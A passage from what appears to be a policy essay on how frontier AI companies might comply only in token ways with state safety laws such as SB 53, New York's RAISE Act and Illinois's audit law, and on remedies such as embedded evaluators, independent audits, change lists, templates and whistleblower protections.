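The first pilot suggests that outsiders can find real problems if a company lets them in. Neither pilot can show, as the Gujarat experiment did, that companies behave better when they expect an inspection. The companies had also agreed to take part, and a company with more to hide might have refused.

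Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. These promises are voluntary, and a company could keep them by admitting one evaluator for a week and showing that person very little. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a right for evaluators to publish unfavourable findings. They would let a company refuse a request for information only if it gave a specific reason. A commitment with those terms would be much harder to meet with a token effort.

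### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different. In December 2025, the governor agreed to sign it if the legislature amended it, and the amendment brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

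New York's RAISE Act adds an office to oversee the law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* reports that the act also allows larger fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But it lacks SB 53's protection for whistleblowers.

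The larger fine probably matters less than the office. In the earlier example of a company choosing between a vague safety document and a substantive one, with a $1 million fine, the chance of being caught had to reach about 18% before the substantive document became cheaper. A $3 million fine lowers this threshold only to 15%. If the chance starts at 5%, an office that raised it to 20% would change the company's decision without a larger fine.

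The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first law in the United States to require AI developers to have independent safety audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely mirroring California's SB 53, and the two laws define catastrophic risk in much the same way. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), whereas California normally allows 15 days.

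The Illinois audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028. They apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the independence criteria cover financial ties.

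But the developer still hires the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, and Gujarat's scheme also had safeguards on paper. Illinois would get better evidence if a state agency assigned the auditors, or at least repeated some of their work.

Other governments are considering audits. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar scheme. Licensing would give auditors a reason not to be too lenient, but only if the government revoked licences in practice.

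### How an audit becomes a token

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could have an outsider check whether it follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews when the paper came out. The paper sets out three versions, from "minimalist" to "comprehensive", and the table gives the first two.

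| | Minimalist | More ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and a specialist in testing AI |
| Evidence | Documents such as organisation charts and public statements | Also internal reports and interviews with staff |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result |
| If the company has broken its framework | No delay to any release | Some delays until it complies in key areas |
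| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review could be a sensible first step for a company that has never had one. It would also suit a company that wanted to say it had been audited without risking anything, because the reviewer might never speak to an engineer and the public would learn only that the review had happened.

Even a thorough review of this kind is seriously limited because it takes the framework as given. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company keeps its promises, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the promises are good enough. Vague promises are easy to keep, so making compliance reviews compulsory could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. The Illinois law may have the same problem. Its auditors check compliance with the law's requirements for frameworks, so they could object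 if a company skipped a required topic but may have no grounds to object to a weak promise.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to do both jobs and to examine the whole company rather than one model at a time. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so for now auditors might not detect it if a company deceived them.

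Their proposals also deal with captive auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat has tested this part of the proposals. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from compulsory audits. That is a reason to have someone else decide how many audits are necessary, though not to reject the idea.

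*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks what they say about them. So far, the state has relied on companies' statements much more than it has checked them. Singer and colleagues advise it to build up the field of organisations that can assess AI companies, and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state will have to draw on a small pool of experts. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's emergency services office.

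Even audits that work bring security risks and expense. An auditor with deep access can leak secrets or be hacked, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping sensitive material on site and recording which files an auditor opens. Some costs are the same however small the company is. Illinois deals with this by exempting companies below its revenue threshold, but Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that rules written for the largest models still affect small firms that build on them.

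An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that findings should expire automatically when the facts behind them change. An annual audit would miss most of the changes at a company that revises its safety policy as often as Anthropic does.

### Change lists, templates and whistleblowers

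The remaining proposals are cheaper, but there is even less evidence about whether they work.

One remedy is to make companies list every change to a safety framework. Zhu compared successive versions and found that companies failed to fully identify 64% of material changes. SB 53 requires a company to publish a changed framework with a justification, but the company can justify the change it wants to discuss and omit the others. A stricter rule could require a marked-up copy and a statement of whether each change made the promise stronger or weaker. It could also require the company to publish both before the new version took effect, instead of up to 30 days afterwards.

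A company could respond by hiding one important change among 200 trivial ones, but readers would still be better off because they could search the list. The bigger problem is that companies might stop improving their frameworks if every edit meant more paperwork and a possible argument with the attorney general. Exempting changes that only make a promise stricter would help, though people would disagree about which changes qualify.

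Fixed templates make gaps easier to see. The EU's template for training-data summaries is the best example, although the few organisations that filled it in well had little to hide. Illinois requires the summaries in its model reports to be machine-readable, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This format would make it easier to compare companies or notice a missing answer.

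A company can give a token response to a template by filling every box with empty statements, like Microsoft's assurance that it followed all relevant laws. Questions that need a number, a name or a yes are harder to answer emptily, but the answers can expose trade secrets, and a regulator may have to accept some of them in confidence. Templates also become outdated, since a form written in 2023 would probably have included very little about AI agents that work on their own for days.

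Outsiders usually can't see whether a company's staff actually use its published policy, but protected whistleblowers could reveal whether they do. California lets covered employees sue an employer that retaliates against them and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company can undermine this right by holding staff to agreements not to criticise the company, even while publishing a generous whistleblowing policy, as the Future of Life Institute found at Meta. Lawmakers could make those agreements unenforceable for safety complaints. It makes sense to send complaints to a regulator first, because some will be mistaken or expose confidential information.

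Audits and whistleblowing can support each other. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. They also warn that employees may censor themselves, which seems more likely if a manager sits in on the interview.

### Matching the signs to the remedies

No single remedy works for every sign of token compliance. For each sign, the table lists a way to check whether the compliance really is token and a counter-measure that might help.

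| Sign | Check | Counter-measure | Evidence for the counter-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales stop at the quota | Count credits earned, bought and saved over several years, and look for waiting lists | Set the quota at the level the government actually wants, with a penalty high enough to enforce it | Canadian simulation |
| A product sells only where the rule applies | Compare sales in similar places without the rule | Count each sale only in the state where it takes place | California's 2018 change, which coincided with several others |
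| Products just clear a threshold | See whether the pile-up moves when the threshold does | Make rewards rise gradually with performance | California's 2018 change, with the same difficulty |
| Audit results sit just inside the limit | Repeat a random sample of the measurements | Assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund | Gujarat experiment |
| A framework is vague about what would stop a release | Compare it with rivals' frameworks and ask for the details in confidence | Have outsiders review whether the promises are adequate | None yet |
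| The regulator gets a different document from the one staff use | Compare both documents with actual release decisions | Embed evaluators and protect whistleblowers | Two short pilots of embedded evaluation |
| Promises weaken without notice | Compare each version with the last | Require a marked-up copy and a full list of changes | None yet |
| A company retreats when the rule weakens | Compare the timing with rivals' retreats and with places where the rule stayed the same | Require public notice before a weaker promise takes effect | None yet |
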